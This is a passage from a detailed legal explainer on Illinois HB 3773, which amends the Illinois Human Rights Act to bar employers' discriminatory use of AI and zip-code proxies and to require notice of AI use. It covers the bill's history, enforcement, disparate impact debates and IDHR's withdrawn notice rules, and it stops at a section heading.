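# Illinois HB 3773: the law against discriminatory use of AI by employers

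## What the law says, how it was passed and how it is enforced

Illinois House Bill 3773 regulates employers' use of artificial intelligence (AI). Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on August 9, 2024, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, as Public Act 103-0804. It amends the Illinois Human Rights Act, the state's main anti-discrimination statute, which covers employment, housing, credit and public accommodations. The law bars employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect on a protected class, meaning a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability on which employers may not legally discriminate. It also bars them from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected class and requires them to tell employees that AI is in use. These provisions are in subdivision (L) of the Act's Section 2-102, which lists the civil rights violations in employment.

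### What subdivision (L) forbids and requires

The operative text in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0804* is about 130 words long and opens with a list of employment decisions: recruiting, hiring and promoting people, renewing their employment, choosing them for training or apprenticeships, disciplining or firing them, and deciding on their tenure and the "terms, privileges, or conditions" of their work. The list is almost word for word the same as the one in subdivision (A), the Illinois Human Rights Act's general ban on discrimination by employers, so HB 3773 did not widen the range of decisions that the Human Rights Act covers. "Terms, privileges, or conditions" is the least specific item and plausibly covers pay, shifts and work assignments.

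For those decisions, an employer now commits a civil rights violation if it uses AI that "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination" tied to a protected class. Subdivision (A) does not mention effects; it bars employers from acting "on the basis of unlawful discrimination". The word "effect" suggests that the AI provision covers disparate impact, which is discrimination that results from a seemingly neutral practice and can be shown without proof of intent. Lawyers disagree about whether the usual defenses apply to such claims.

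The zip code ban follows in the same sentence, and its grammar is odd. The employer may not "use artificial intelligence that has the effect" described, "or to use zip codes as a proxy for protected classes". The second half doesn't mention AI, so read literally, it also covers a recruiter who sorts paper applications by address. The subdivision's heading, "Use of artificial intelligence", favors a narrower reading in which the ban applies only when the employer uses AI.

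Paragraph (2) makes it a violation for an employer to fail to notify an employee that it is using AI "for the purposes described in paragraph (1)". Those purposes are most naturally read as the listed employment decisions, not discrimination, so an employer with a fair tool must still give notice. The paragraph doesn't specify a deadline, form or content for the notice. The legislature left those to the Illinois Department of Human Rights (IDHR), which investigates charges under the Act, and ordered it to adopt any necessary rules, including rules on when notice is due, how far ahead and by what means. IDHR published proposed notice rules on May 15, 2026 and withdrew them on June 2.

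### Which tools count as AI

The Act defines AI as a machine-based system that "infers" from its input how to produce outputs that can influence a physical or virtual environment, whether its objectives are explicit or implicit. These outputs include predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. The definition expressly includes generative AI, which the Act defines separately as an automated system that answers human prompts with text, images, audio, video or other material of the kind a person would otherwise produce.

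A model trained on a company's past hires to score new résumés meets the definition because it infers a ranking that influences who gets an interview. A general-purpose chatbot also meets it if a recruiter pastes in forty cover letters and asks for the best five.

It is doubtful whether a fixed filter counts as AI under the law. Suppose an application form asks whether the candidate holds a commercial driver's license, and the software rejects everyone who ticks "no". The software produces a decision from an input, but it applies a rule that a person wrote, which is hard to call inference. Byte Back, a law-firm blog on data privacy, observed that the Illinois definition is very similar to the one in Colorado's AI Act but lacks that law's exemptions. An Illinois employer therefore has no list of excluded software to rely on, and whether the law covers a program depends on what "infers" means.

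### Whom the law binds and protects

The law covers employers of almost any size. An employer is anyone who employs one or more people in Illinois during 20 or more calendar weeks in the year of the alleged violation or the year before. The 20-week minimum does not apply when the complaint concerns disability, pregnancy or sexual harassment. State and local government bodies, parties to public contracts and joint apprenticeship committees are employers regardless of how many people they employ. The definition has one exception, for religious bodies. A church, for example, does not count as an employer when it employs people of a particular religion for work connected with its own activities.

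The Act's definition of "employee" covers anyone who performs paid services in Illinois for an employer, apprentices, and applicants for apprenticeships. The definition does not mention ordinary job applicants, although the law's list of covered decisions begins with recruitment and hiring. Byte Back concluded that applicants are probably protected, both because the list includes those decisions and because the Act has applied to applicants in other contexts. The law firm Epstein Becker & Green, writing in the National Law Review's *Illinois Prohibits Discriminatory Artificial Intelligence in Employment Decisions* (2024), likewise advised employers to plan on notifying applicants as well as staff. This reading is sensible because excluding applicants would leave "recruitment" with almost no meaning. Subdivision (L) does not cover unpaid interns, because the Act treats them as employees only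 for purposes of sexual harassment.

Subdivision (L) names only employers. Its text does not support the law-firm summaries that extend it to employment agencies and labor unions. The legislature named agencies and unions elsewhere in Section 2-102 when it meant to bind them. Subdivision (B) covers agencies, subdivision (C) covers unions, and the sexual harassment clause lists both alongside employers. (L) does bind an agency or union as an employer of its own staff. When a staffing agency uses AI to screen candidates for a client, the screening falls under subdivision (B), the older ban on discriminatory referrals, which does not require notice of AI use. (L) does not mention companies that build and sell hiring software.

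### From predictive analytics to AI

The bill was originally narrower. Its House sponsor, Chicago Democrat Jaime Andrade, had already carried a similar measure, HB 1811, through the House by a vote of 104–0. Rep. Jaime Andrade's *Andrade Bill Fighting Racial Bias in Predictive Data Analytics Passes House* describes the concern that personal data, such as the restaurants and neighborhoods a person frequents, would let racial bias into decisions about hiring and credit.

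Andrade filed HB 3773 on February 17, 2023, under the short title "Limit Predictive Analytics Use". According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 3773*, the original text covered hiring and consumer credit. It would have barred employers that used "predictive data analytics" from considering an applicant's race, or a zip code used as a proxy for race, to reject that applicant. It would also have barred lenders from using such analytics to assign risk factors to a consumer's race or zip code and then refusing credit on that basis. Anyone who judged the creditworthiness of more than 50 Illinois residents a year would have had to devise procedures to prevent this. The bill also protected the use of predictive analytics to support the inclusion of diverse candidates.

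The bill stalled in March 2023 and did not move again until January 2024. The House then worked on the definition of "predictive data analytics". One amendment, which LegiScan's *Bill Amendment* reproduces, defined it as machine learning algorithms that analyze "a person's behavior or characteristics"; a later one changed this to automated machine learning algorithms for statistically predicting outcomes. The Labor & Commerce Committee approved the bill 27–0, and the Illinois General Assembly's *House Committee Roll Call* (2024) lists Republicans such as Blaine Wilhour and Dan Ugaste among the ayes. The full House passed it 106–0 on April 19, 2024, with one member voting "present".

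In the Senate the bill met its first recorded opposition, a 6–3 vote in the Judiciary Committee on May 8. Six days later the Senate sponsor, Javier Cervantes, filed Senate Amendment 3, which replaced the entire text. It made four large changes:

- AI, with the definitions now in the Act, took the place of predictive data analytics.
- The ban covered every protected class in the Act's employment article, where the House bill had singled out race.
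- Employers acquired the duty to give notice.
- The consumer credit half disappeared.

The final Act also omits the clause protecting diversity efforts. The House bill restricted what information employers could consider, whereas the Senate amendment regulates results, so an employer can violate it with a system that is never given anyone's race.

The Judiciary Committee approved the amendment 9–0 on May 15. The three earlier no votes were gone once the credit provisions were, which suggests that lenders' concerns had caused the opposition, though the official history doesn't include reasons. The Senate passed the bill 57–0 the same day. In the Illinois Senate's *Senate Transcript* (2024), Cervantes summarizes the amendment and reports no opposition, and no other senator speaks.

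The House still had to accept the Senate's version, and did so by 100–15 on May 24. The debate takes up about a page of the Illinois House of Representatives' *Transcription Debate* (2024). Abdelnasser Rashid presented the bill because Andrade was absent, and told members that it "prevents employment discrimination in AI systems". The only questions came from Patrick Windhorst, a Republican leader, who asked "for purposes of legislative intent" whether employers could still use predictive analytics to find applicants within a certain distance of the workplace. Rashid replied that the bill was not intended to limit that. Windhorst then asked about jobs where location is essential, and Rashid answered that employers could use such analytics where proximity "is essential to a job or position". The second answer includes a condition that the first does not. An employer that screens by commuting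 distance for a job that anyone could do from home could cite the first answer but not the second, though neither is in the statute.

Nobody explained the 15 no votes, and no member spoke against the bill. The House committee had recommended the Senate version 28–0 four days earlier. The most likely cause is that the Senate had made the bill much broader than the version the House had approved without dissent, but that is a guess.

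The sponsors gave fuller reasons in press releases. In *Andrade, Rashid Pass Bill Cracking Down on AI-Based Discrimination*, Rep. Jaime Andrade argued that AI "could easily circumvent well-meaning and effective anti-discrimination measures". In *Cervantes law will protect workers from discriminatory use of AI*, Sen. Javier Cervantes objected to using predictive models to single out workers from lower-income and minority communities, though not to the models themselves. However, these statements are a poor guide to what subdivision (L) means. Rashid and Cervantes both described a ban on *considering* race or zip codes, which was the House bill's approach. Andrade's release on final passage still described the credit provisions that the Senate had removed.

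### From a charge to a remedy

HB 3773 relies on the Act's existing enforcement process, so a complaint about AI is handled like any other employment complaint. Two changes to that process have taken effect since the bill was signed.

The first step is a charge filed with IDHR. The deadline for employment violations is two years from the incident, a limit that took effect on January 1, 2025, according to the Illinois Department of Human Rights' *IDHR Extends Statute of Limitations* (2024). Before that it was 300 days, and out-of-date copies of the statute still give that figure. An applicant rejected by a discriminatory screening tool in March 2026 therefore has until March 2028 to file. The charge must be in writing and under oath or affirmation. IDHR can also issue a charge itself.

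IDHR then investigates. Until 2026, it had to hold a fact-finding conference, a meeting with both parties, on every charge. Senate Bill 2487, which the governor signed on August 15, 2025, made the conference discretionary. The parties can still jointly request one if each submits a written request within 90 days of the charge and both agree to give IDHR another 120 days, according to Vedder Price's *2026 Amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act Are a Mixed Bag*. Fisher Phillips's *Illinois No Longer Mandates Fact-Finding Conferences for Agency Charges* (2025) notes that the change applies to every charge pending or filed on or after January 1, 2026. HB 3773 took effect the same day, so no charge under subdivision (L) has carried a right to a conference.

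After the IDHR stage, the complainant can take the case to the Illinois Human Rights Commission, a separate body where an administrative law judge hears the evidence, or to a state or federal court. Byte Back quotes IDHR's own list of possible remedies:

- back pay and lost benefits
- hiring, promotion or reinstatement, or front pay (future wages) where reinstatement is impossible
- damages for emotional harm
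- a cleared personnel file
- attorney's fees and costs

The Commission can also order an employer to stop the practice and to post notices.

Senate Bill 2487 added civil penalties to these. According to FordHarrison's *2025 Amendments to Illinois Human Rights Act*, the Commission can impose a penalty "to vindicate the public interest" for each specific act that violates the Act, and the money goes to the state, not to the complainant. The maximum for a first violation is $16,000 per act and per aggrieved party. These penalties can add up with AI, because one tool usually processes many people. If an employer ran 50 workers through a discriminatory promotion model, the maximum would be $800,000 before any back pay or damages.

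It is harder to predict whether the Commission would count 50 workers as 50 injured parties if their employer only failed to give them notice. But the Act is stricter about this notice than about an older one, the standard summary of employees' rights required by subdivision (K). An employer that fails to post that summary can get 30 days to correct the omission before IDHR starts a charge, while subdivision (L) has no such grace period.

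### Duties the law does not impose

Subdivision (L) does not require employers to audit their tools for bias, write an impact assessment or obtain anyone's consent. Byte Back and Epstein Becker & Green both made this point in 2024 and contrasted Illinois with Colorado and New York City, whose laws do require testing or assessments. Both also thought employers might want to test their tools anyway. The reason is the effects ban, under which an employer can be liable for its selection rates even if it never looked at them. But no regulator will ask to see those rates until someone files a charge. Much of the law's practical force therefore depends on the notice duty, because a worker who does not know that a model scored her has little reason to file one.

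An earlier Illinois law, the Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act of 2019, does require consent. Before using AI to analyze applicants' video interviews, an employer must notify them, explain how the AI works and what characteristics it evaluates, and get their agreement. Illinois Senate Democrats' *Connor's measure to eliminate racial bias in AI hiring processes advances out* describes House Bill 53 of 2021, which added a reporting duty for companies that rely on such screening to select candidates.

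## What counts as discrimination by AI

Subdivision (L) forbids AI that "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination". The Illinois Human Rights Act defines "unlawful discrimination", but not "discrimination" alone, the term used in subdivision (L). Lawyers who have written about the clause mostly agree that an employer can violate it unintentionally. It is less clear whether an employer whose AI produces unequal results may defend them as necessary to the business. On a strict reading, it may not. On other readings, the clause may include ordinary disparate impact law, with its business necessity defense, or may only restate what the Act already prohibited.

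### An example with numbers

Suppose an employer uses an AI model to screen 200 job applicants from group A and 200 from group B. The model passes 100 from group A and 60 from group B, so the selection rates are 50% and 30%, and the ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.6. Under the four-fifths guideline, a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 usually counts as evidence of adverse impact. The ratio would have been 0.8 if the model had passed 80 applicants from group B.

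The ratio alone does not show whether the gap could be due to chance. Overall, 160 of the 400 people passed, a rate of 0.4. If the model treated both groups alike, the standard error of the difference between their pass rates would be √(0.4 × 0.6 × (1/200 + 1/200)), or about 0.049. The actual gap of 0.20 is about 4.1 times that (z ≈ 4.1), and the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance is only about 1 in 20,000. If the employer had screened ten people from each group and passed five and three, the ratio would still be 0.6, but z would be about 0.9, and chance could easily explain the gap.

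Subdivision (L) sets no threshold of either kind. But figures like these are where a case under it would start.

### Whether unequal results are enough

The best argument for the strict reading comes from the Act's housing article. The same General Assembly that passed HB 3773 also banned housing "criteria or methods" that "have the effect of subjecting individuals to unlawful discrimination". However, *775 ILCS 5/3-102* allows such criteria when a substantial and legitimate purpose, unrelated to discrimination, requires them and no less discriminatory practice could serve that purpose. Subdivision (L) words its ban in nearly the same way but includes no such defense. Courts often presume that a legislature that writes a defense into one provision and omits it from another did so on purpose.

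The drafters must have been familiar with the idea, because the pregnancy provisions of the same Section 2-102 use the phrase "business necessity" and excuse employers from accommodations that would cause "undue hardship".

On the strict reading, the employer in the example is liable once a complainant shows that the model caused the gap, even if the people who passed went on to do the job better. Hardly anyone has endorsed this reading outright. Techne AI's *Illinois HB 3773 Compliance Guide*, a vendor's publication, comes closest. It calls the law "strict liability" but explains this as "no intent defense". That phrase concerns motive, and an employer with no bad motive could still need a business necessity defense.

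The strict reading is also awkward because a hospital whose AI looked for nursing experience would be liable if fewer men than women had any, while a hospital whose clerk applied the same criterion by hand could defend it. And the effect the law bans is "discrimination", which need not mean a difference in results.

### Whether the usual defense applies

Most law-firm commentary describes the clause as a disparate impact rule. Byte Back's *Illinois passes bill to regulate use of artificial intelligence in employment settings* (2024) concluded that it covers disproportionate effects "even if there is no discriminatory motive". SHRM's *Illinois Amends the Human Rights Act*, a digest from the human resources association, quotes the law firm Mayer Brown using the same words, so these are hardly independent opinions. Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence in Employment Update* (2024) also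 describes a ban on discriminatory impact. None of these passages addresses the defense, but disparate impact rules in American employment law normally include one.

The defense goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the US Supreme Court's 1971 decision under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal employment discrimination statute. Christlieb, Topic and colleagues (2026) recount the case in *Illinois Enacts Laws Codifying Disparate Impact and Requiring Jury Duty Pay*, written for the employer-side firm Littler. Duke Power required a high school diploma and passing scores on aptitude tests. These requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and the company had not shown that the requirements were sufficiently related to doing the job. If it had, it could have kept them.

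Illinois courts have twice read a similar defense into a statute that does not contain one. Of the two statutes, the Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003, which binds state and local government, is closer in wording to HB 3773. It bans methods of administration that "have the effect of subjecting individuals to discrimination" because of race, color, national origin or gender, according to the text in FindLaw's *Discrimination prohibited*. In *Central Austin Neighborhood Ass'n v. City of Chicago* (2014), residents alleged that police answered 911 calls more slowly in Black and Hispanic neighborhoods. The Illinois Appellate Court held that judges could decide whether the city's policies justified any disparity, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's summary. That holding implies that unequal effects alone do not violate the Act.

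The legislators who passed the 2003 act said they were copying federal law. In *Illinois Native American Bar Assoc. v. University of Illinois*, a 2006 case about a university mascot, the Appellate Court relied on their comments when it found that the act created no new rights and only opened the state courts to existing federal claims. A federal judge in the Northern District of Illinois followed that decision in *Jackson v. CERPA* (2010). He dismissed a Black-owned petroleum company's claim against the state transportation department because the company offered a few raw numbers and no analysis of their significance. The legislative record of HB 3773 contains no comparable statement about federal law.

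The other precedent concerns employment. In 1984 the Illinois Appellate Court ruled on a complaint by Walter Clifton, a Black applicant whom Burnham City Hospital in Champaign had turned down for a pharmacy technician job. The statute then in force forbade refusing to hire someone "because of" race and mentioned neither effects nor defenses. The court nevertheless applied a three-step test from federal case law:

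1. The complainant shows that a neutral practice has a significantly discriminatory impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice has a "manifest relationship" to the job.
3. The complainant can still win by proving that the practice was a pretext for discrimination.

Clifton failed at the first step. The hospital had rejected him over an unexplained employment gap in his application. An administrative law judge had reasoned that such a rule must hurt Black applicants, because the 1970 census put unemployment at 8.4% for Black workers and 4% for white workers. The court replied that unemployment rates do not show how many people in each group have gaps. If unemployed Black workers were out of work for twice as long as unemployed white workers, the share with gaps could be the same in both groups.

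The complainant in the AI example has much better evidence because the figures are the model's own pass rates. Under ordinary disparate impact law, the employer would therefore have to justify the screen. It might show that the model scores a sample of the actual work and that high scorers made fewer errors once hired. If it can show only that the model gives higher scores to people who resemble the employer's current staff, it will probably lose.

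### Whether the clause adds anything

Statements by the Illinois Department of Human Rights (IDHR) support the reading that HB 3773 restates existing law, though they concern a different bill. In February 2026, IDHR proposed a general ban on disparate impact and said the ban would create no new rights. Its announcement, *IDHR, State Senator Adriane Johnson Announce Legislation to Strengthen Anti-Discrimination Protections* (2026), explains that IDHR and the Illinois Human Rights Commission had recognized disparate impact for decades. The Commission's public flyer, *The Illinois Human Rights Act* (2022), lists it as one of three general categories of discrimination. If the agencies are right, discriminatory AI screening was already illegal in Illinois before HB 3773 took effect on January 1, 2026.

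Courts dislike interpretations that make a provision redundant, but Section 2-102 already contains a redundant provision. Subdivision (I) bans pregnancy discrimination in hiring, promotion and other employment decisions, although subdivision (A) also protects pregnancy. Even if the rest of subdivision (L) were redundant, it would still add the notice duty and the zip code clause.

An employer could instead use the restatement argument to claim that subdivision (L) covers only intentional discrimination because the Act already did. The numbers in the example would then be only circumstantial evidence of motive. But this reading makes the word "effect" superfluous.

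| Reading | Can the employer justify the gap? | Outcome in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal results are enough | No | Liable if the model caused the gap |
| Ordinary disparate impact law | Yes, by showing that the screen is job-related and necessary | Liable unless it proves this, and sometimes even then |
| Restatement, if the Act already covered effects | Yes, in the same way | The same as under ordinary disparate impact law |
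| Restatement, if the Act covered only intent | It need not | Not liable without proof of motive |

Courts will most likely apply ordinary disparate impact law. That reading gives both "effect" and "discrimination" a meaning, and it fits how Illinois courts have handled similar statutes. The contrast with the housing clause is still a serious argument against this reading, so an employer that relies on business necessity takes some risk until a court rules.

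### Applicants, zip codes and protected classes

All of this assumes that the 400 people are "employees". If they are outside applicants, the employer can argue that subdivision (L) does not cover them, because the Act's definition of "employee" does not mention applicants and the pregnancy provisions, which say "job applicant or employee", show that the legislature knew how to cover both. If that argument succeeded, the claim under subdivision (L) would fail whatever "discrimination" means, but subdivision (A) would still protect the applicants.

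The ban probably covers job applicants. The law refers to recruitment and hiring, and its definition says that "employee" *includes* the people it lists, which leaves room for others. Commentary in the National Law Review assumes that AI must not have a discriminatory effect on applicants.

It is unclear whether the zip code clause applies when no AI is involved. Crowell & Moring presented it as a separate ban on employers, which is the literal reading. The subdivision's heading and the bill's history favor a narrower reading, in which the clause covers only the use of AI. The original House text restricted zip codes only within predictive analytics. The dispute matters less than it seems to, because a recruiter who discards paper applications from certain zip codes to avoid Black applicants already violates subdivision (A).

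The second problem is what makes a zip code a "proxy". In a segregated city, almost every use of zip codes correlates with race. If correlation were enough, the clause would ban nearly all of these uses, including the distance screening that the bill's House presenter said it was not meant to limit. The legislature also included "effect" in the AI half of the sentence but not in the zip code half. Both points suggest that the zip code must stand in for the protected class, not merely correlate with it.

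A court could find that an employer used zip codes as a proxy for race even if nobody at the company intended it or knew. For example, a model trained on past hires might score residents of a mostly Black zip code differently from residents of a mostly white one that is equally far from the warehouse. Commuting time cannot explain the difference, and the model may well have learned to use the zip code as a substitute for race. Other substitutes, such as first names or colleges, fall outside the zip code clause, so a complainant would have to challenge them under the law's ban on AI use that has a discriminatory effect.

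The law bans discrimination on the basis of "protected classes under this Article", but the employment article has no list with that name. The bill's official synopsis, reproduced in LegiScan's *IL HB3773*, says "identified under the Article", which doesn't clarify the term. Race, sex, age, disability and the other grounds of "unlawful discrimination" must count, even though their definition is in Article 1. Citizenship status and work authorization status probably count too, because subdivision (A) names them.

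It is less clear whether arrest and conviction records are protected classes. The Commission's flyer includes arrest records in its answer about protected classes, but Christlieb and colleagues note that the statute never expressly lists either kind of record as a protected class. This matters for AI background checks, which give people with convictions lower scores by design. The Illinois Department of Human Rights' *Conviction Record Protections* tells employers that they may not bar everyone with a conviction, but the Act lets them consider a conviction that is substantially related to the job. If conviction records are a protected class and unequal results are enough to prove discrimination, an AI tool that did only what the Act permits would still be illegal. This is another reason to doubt the strict reading.

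### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate impact law. On April 23, 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to make that enforcement a low priority. The order also revoked presidential approval of Justice Department regulations that had barred recipients of federal funds from using methods with unintended discriminatory effects, according to Berkshire Associates' *Illinois Joins Other States in Codifying Disparate Impact Liability*. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, then asked the Justice Department for a legal opinion. The department answered that liability based on discriminatory effects, without evidence of intent, is constitutionally problematic. Christlieb and colleagues report that the EEOC has declined to investigate disparate impact charges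 and dropped several lawsuits or claims. Private plaintiffs can still sue under Title VII.

The order's main argument is that disparate impact law pushes employers toward racial balancing. In the example, the quickest way to raise the ratio from 0.6 to 0.8 is to lower the passing score for group B, which would be intentional discrimination. Defenders of disparate impact law can reply that an employer can legally validate the screen or replace it with one that predicts performance as well and excludes fewer people.

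Illinois responded with the Civil Rights Safeguard Act (SB 3777), which Governor Pritzker signed on July 31, 2026. IDHR's director, Jim Bennett, argued that the state needs disparate impact law to reach discrimination "built into systems, even when it isn't explicit". Women Employed's *Illinois Leaders Gather to Celebrate Governor's Signage* (2026) cites the executive order as part of the background. The order was not the only cause, since Senator Robert Martwick had filed a similar bill more than two months before the order (Illinois General Assembly, *Illinois Senate Bill SB1666*, 2025).

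LegiScan's *IL SB3777* (2026) lists 34 sponsors for the new act, all Democrats, and final votes of 72–38 in the House and 41–14 in the Senate, although Windy City Times' *Illinois human rights protections strengthened by newly signed bipartisan legislation* (2026) calls the act bipartisan. HB 3773 had passed the Senate with no votes against it. Christlieb and colleagues' main worry for employers is criminal background checks, which people with arrest or conviction records can challenge under the new act.

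### What the Civil Rights Safeguard Act changes

*Public Act 104-0744* adds Section 2-103.5 to the Illinois Human Rights Act. The section prohibits employers, employment agencies and unions from using "criteria or methods" that have the effect of subjecting individuals to discrimination in any act covered by Section 2-102. "Criteria or methods" includes practices, policies and groups of either. Kilpatrick expects the term to cover algorithmic decision tools (*Illinois Enacts Civil Rights Safeguard Act*, 2026), and there is no obvious reason it wouldn't.

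Unlike subdivision (L), the new section states the defense. The employer must show that its criteria are job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity. If it succeeds, the complainant can still win by showing that another practice would meet the same need with a less discriminatory effect. Suppose the employer in the example proves that its model predicts good work. The complainant would still win by showing that a different setting would pass 95 people from group A and 85 from group B and produce equally good hires. Title VII has a similar last step but also requires that the employer refused to adopt the alternative, which the Illinois text does not.

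The enacted law contains no rule of liberal construction, although the original bill did. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3777* (2026), the bill as introduced, would have required courts to read the Human Rights Act broadly regardless of how federal courts read similar laws. In its own *SB3777* (2026), which describes that earlier version, the Illinois Department of Human Rights praised the rule for making federal law "the floor, not the ceiling". That is hard to reconcile with the department's claim that the bill only preserved a standard employers had used for 50 years. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 3777* (2026), a House amendment of May 29, removed the rule and replaced the original employment defense, a "substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interest", with the job-related test. Illinois courts can therefore still follow federal precedent, even if it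 becomes less favorable to complainants.

The act almost certainly takes effect on June 1, 2027, the date given in the official text and on LegiScan, although IDHR, Kilpatrick and Orrick's *Illinois expands state disparate-impact liability to lending and credit decisions* (2026) give January 1, 2027. The Illinois constitution delays a bill passed after May 31 until the following June unless the legislature sets an earlier date by a three-fifths vote. This bill passed on June 1 and sets no date.

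The act redefines the term "unlawful discrimination" to include discrimination "by purpose or effect", but it does not amend subdivision (L), which doesn't use the term. From June 2027, a complainant will therefore be able to challenge the same AI screen under two provisions, only one of which has a written defense.

If unequal results are enough to violate subdivision (L), complainants will use it whenever AI is involved, and employers will face a stricter rule for a model than for a paper test. Employers will argue that a legislature that had just written a business necessity defense for every other hiring method cannot have meant to deny it for AI. Complainants can reply that the legislature could have added the defense to subdivision (L) but left the text unchanged. The employers' argument is somewhat stronger, because the new section applies to "any act as set forth in Section 2-102",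 which includes subdivision (L). But the legislature's actions in 2026 are weak evidence of what an earlier legislature meant in 2024.

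## When employers must tell workers about AI

Paragraph (2) of subdivision (L) requires employers to tell workers about AI used "for the purposes described in paragraph (1)". Those purposes could be the employment decisions that paragraph (1) lists or the discrimination that it forbids. An employer whose AI treats every group alike would violate subdivision (L) by not telling workers about it under the first reading, but not under the second.

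### Whether fair tools require notice

The National Federation of Independent Business (NFIB 2025) described the law as requiring notice when employers use AI in employment decisions "for the purpose of discrimination". The phrase comes from a short news item and may be a loose paraphrase, but there is a textual argument for it. Paragraph (1), which the notice requirement refers to, covers only AI use that has a discriminatory effect, and its list of decisions just sets where the ban applies. A legislature that wanted notice of every use could have written "for the decisions listed in paragraph (1)".

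This reading would require an employer to tell its workers that it was using AI to discriminate against them, and no employer is going to do that. The duty would matter only after someone had proved discrimination, when it would add a second violation. NFIB's wording is also narrower than the statute, because it refers to purpose while paragraph (1) concerns effects. Replacing "purpose" with "effect" would hardly help, since an employer often can't know a tool's effect until it has used the tool for some time.

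"Purposes" is a more natural word for hiring, promotion and discharge, since employers use AI to make those decisions. The legislature also told IDHR to write rules on the circumstances that require notice, which would be odd if notice were required only when an employer's use of AI broke the law. Foley & Lardner's *Illinois Takes Aim at Artificial Intelligence in Employment* (2025) advises that employers must disclose AI used at any of the listed "touchpoints", and McDonald Hopkins' *Illinois now requires employers to disclose the use of AI* likewise extends the duty to any employment-related decision.

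IDHR also reads the notice requirement broadly. Its proposed rules would have required notice whether or not the AI had "the purpose or effect of subjecting employees to unlawful discrimination". Illinois courts usually give weight to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute it administers, but IDHR has withdrawn the proposal, so it deserves less weight than a rule in force. The broad reading is very likely correct even without IDHR's support.

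The statute does not specify how much AI involvement triggers the notice requirement. An employer might use a model that rejects applicants by itself, or only a chatbot that tidies up an interviewer's notes. Workplace Privacy Report's *Illinois Draft AI Notice Regulations* (2025) describes the law as requiring notice when AI "influences or facilitates" employment decisions, but that test comes from IDHR's draft regulations and is not in the statute.

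### Whether applicants have a right to notice

Paragraph (2) requires notice to "an employee", and here too it is unclear whether that word includes outside applicants. An employer could argue that it need only tell its current staff that it recruits with AI. That would be a strange result, because the people the tool judges are the applicants.

Most commentary assumes that the law covers applicants. Burke Warren's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Withdraws Proposed AI in Employment Rules* (2026) and Bloomberg Government's *Illinois Proposes Notice Rules for AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) both describe it as requiring notice to them. IDHR's proposed rules would have required notice to employees "including prospective employees". But an agency cannot extend a statute to people the statute excludes, so the rules would not have protected applicants if a court had held that they were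 not employees. A current employee who applies for a promotion has a right to notice however the statute is read. Outside applicants probably have that right too, and an employer can remove the risk by including a sentence of notice in the job advertisement.

### What the proposed rules would have required

The Illinois Department of Human Rights published its *Notice of Proposed Amendments* (2026) on May 15 in the Illinois Register, the state's official journal of rulemaking. None of its provisions are in force. The central one would bar employers from using AI in any covered employment decision, the rules' term for the decisions listed in subdivision (L), unless they notify employees, prospective employees and any union representing them.

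"Use" meant any instance in which an AI system's output "influences or facilitates" a covered employment decision. An employer therefore could not avoid the duty to tell workers by having a manager make the final decision.

The rules gave seven examples of uses that generally required notice. Five mainly concerned hiring:

- computer-based tests or games that predict performance, measure skills or personality, or screen people
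- directing job advertisements at particular groups or areas
- screening résumés for particular terms or patterns
- analyzing faces, voices or word choice in interviews
- analyzing data about a person that the employer acquired from third parties

The other two concerned current workers. One was monitoring productivity or compliance to produce scores or flags for use in discipline. The second was assigning tasks or schedules that affect pay, bonuses or benefits. For example, a delivery company that used AI to assign its best-paid routes would have had to tell its drivers.

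Employers did not have to disclose AI that they used for business purposes other than employment decisions, such as designing a job posting, or in ways "merely incidental" to an employment decision. Ordinary software, such as spreadsheets and spellcheckers, was exempt unless it inferred predictions or recommendations about a covered employment decision. Employers also did not have to disclose AI features that they had but did not use for such decisions.

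The line between "facilitates" and "merely incidental" would probably have caused the most disputes. Software that finds a free hour for an interview helps with hiring but doesn't affect who gets the job. This use is probably incidental, but the rules included no example of an incidental use.

#### When and where

Employers would have had to notify current employees and their unions every year, and also within 30 days after adopting a new or "substantially updated" AI product, system or process. The rules did not define a substantial update. Chatbot developers replace their models several times a year, and an employer could not have known whether each replacement required a new notice. The 30-day grace period was also hard to reconcile with the central provision, which banned any use of AI without notice.

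Applicants would have received notice in the job posting. That works badly for targeted advertising, one of IDHR's examples, because people who aren't shown the advertisement never see the notice.

An employer had to use all four of these channels, as far as they applied:

1. any employee handbook, manual or policy document
2. a conspicuous place on the premises where it customarily posts notices
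3. an intranet or website where it customarily posts notices, with a conspicuous link from the homepage of any external website
4. every job notice or posting

A business without a website did not have to create one, and a social media page did not count as a website.

#### What the notice had to contain

The notice had six required items:

1. the AI system's developer, and its product name and vendor if it had them
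2. the covered employment decisions that it influenced or facilitated
3. its purpose, including the categories of personal information or employee data that it collected or processed
4. the types of job for which the employer would use it
5. a contact for questions
6. the right to request a reasonable accommodation, and how to do so

The employer did not have to reveal trade secrets, legally protected information or anything that would create a security risk when it described the purpose. The notice had to be in plain language, available in the languages the workforce commonly spoke, and reasonably accessible to employees with disabilities. It did not have to include error rates, bias test results or the reasons for an individual decision. An applicant would have learned the name of the product that scored her résumé, but not her score.

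#### Recruiters, vendors and records

The rules also treated an employer's "agent" as an employer. An agent was any third party that acted on the employer's behalf to "exercise control over the employer's actions" in a covered employment decision. A recruiter who decides which candidates a client sees would probably qualify. A company that only sells screening software probably would not, since its customer still decides how to use the scores. A vendor that ran the screening itself would be harder to classify. The rules did not explain whether one notice could serve for both the employer and its agent. The agent provision was also legally vulnerable, because subdivision (L) names only employers.

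IDHR's proposal would have required employers to keep their AI notices, and records of the AI use itself, for three years after the use. It would also have raised the retention period for applications, personnel files and job descriptions from one year to three. IDHR linked the update to the longer deadline for filing employment charges, now two years. Because the proposal never took effect, the one-year period remains, and an employer can lawfully discard an applicant's file a year before her deadline to file a charge.

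### A ten-person shop with a chatbot

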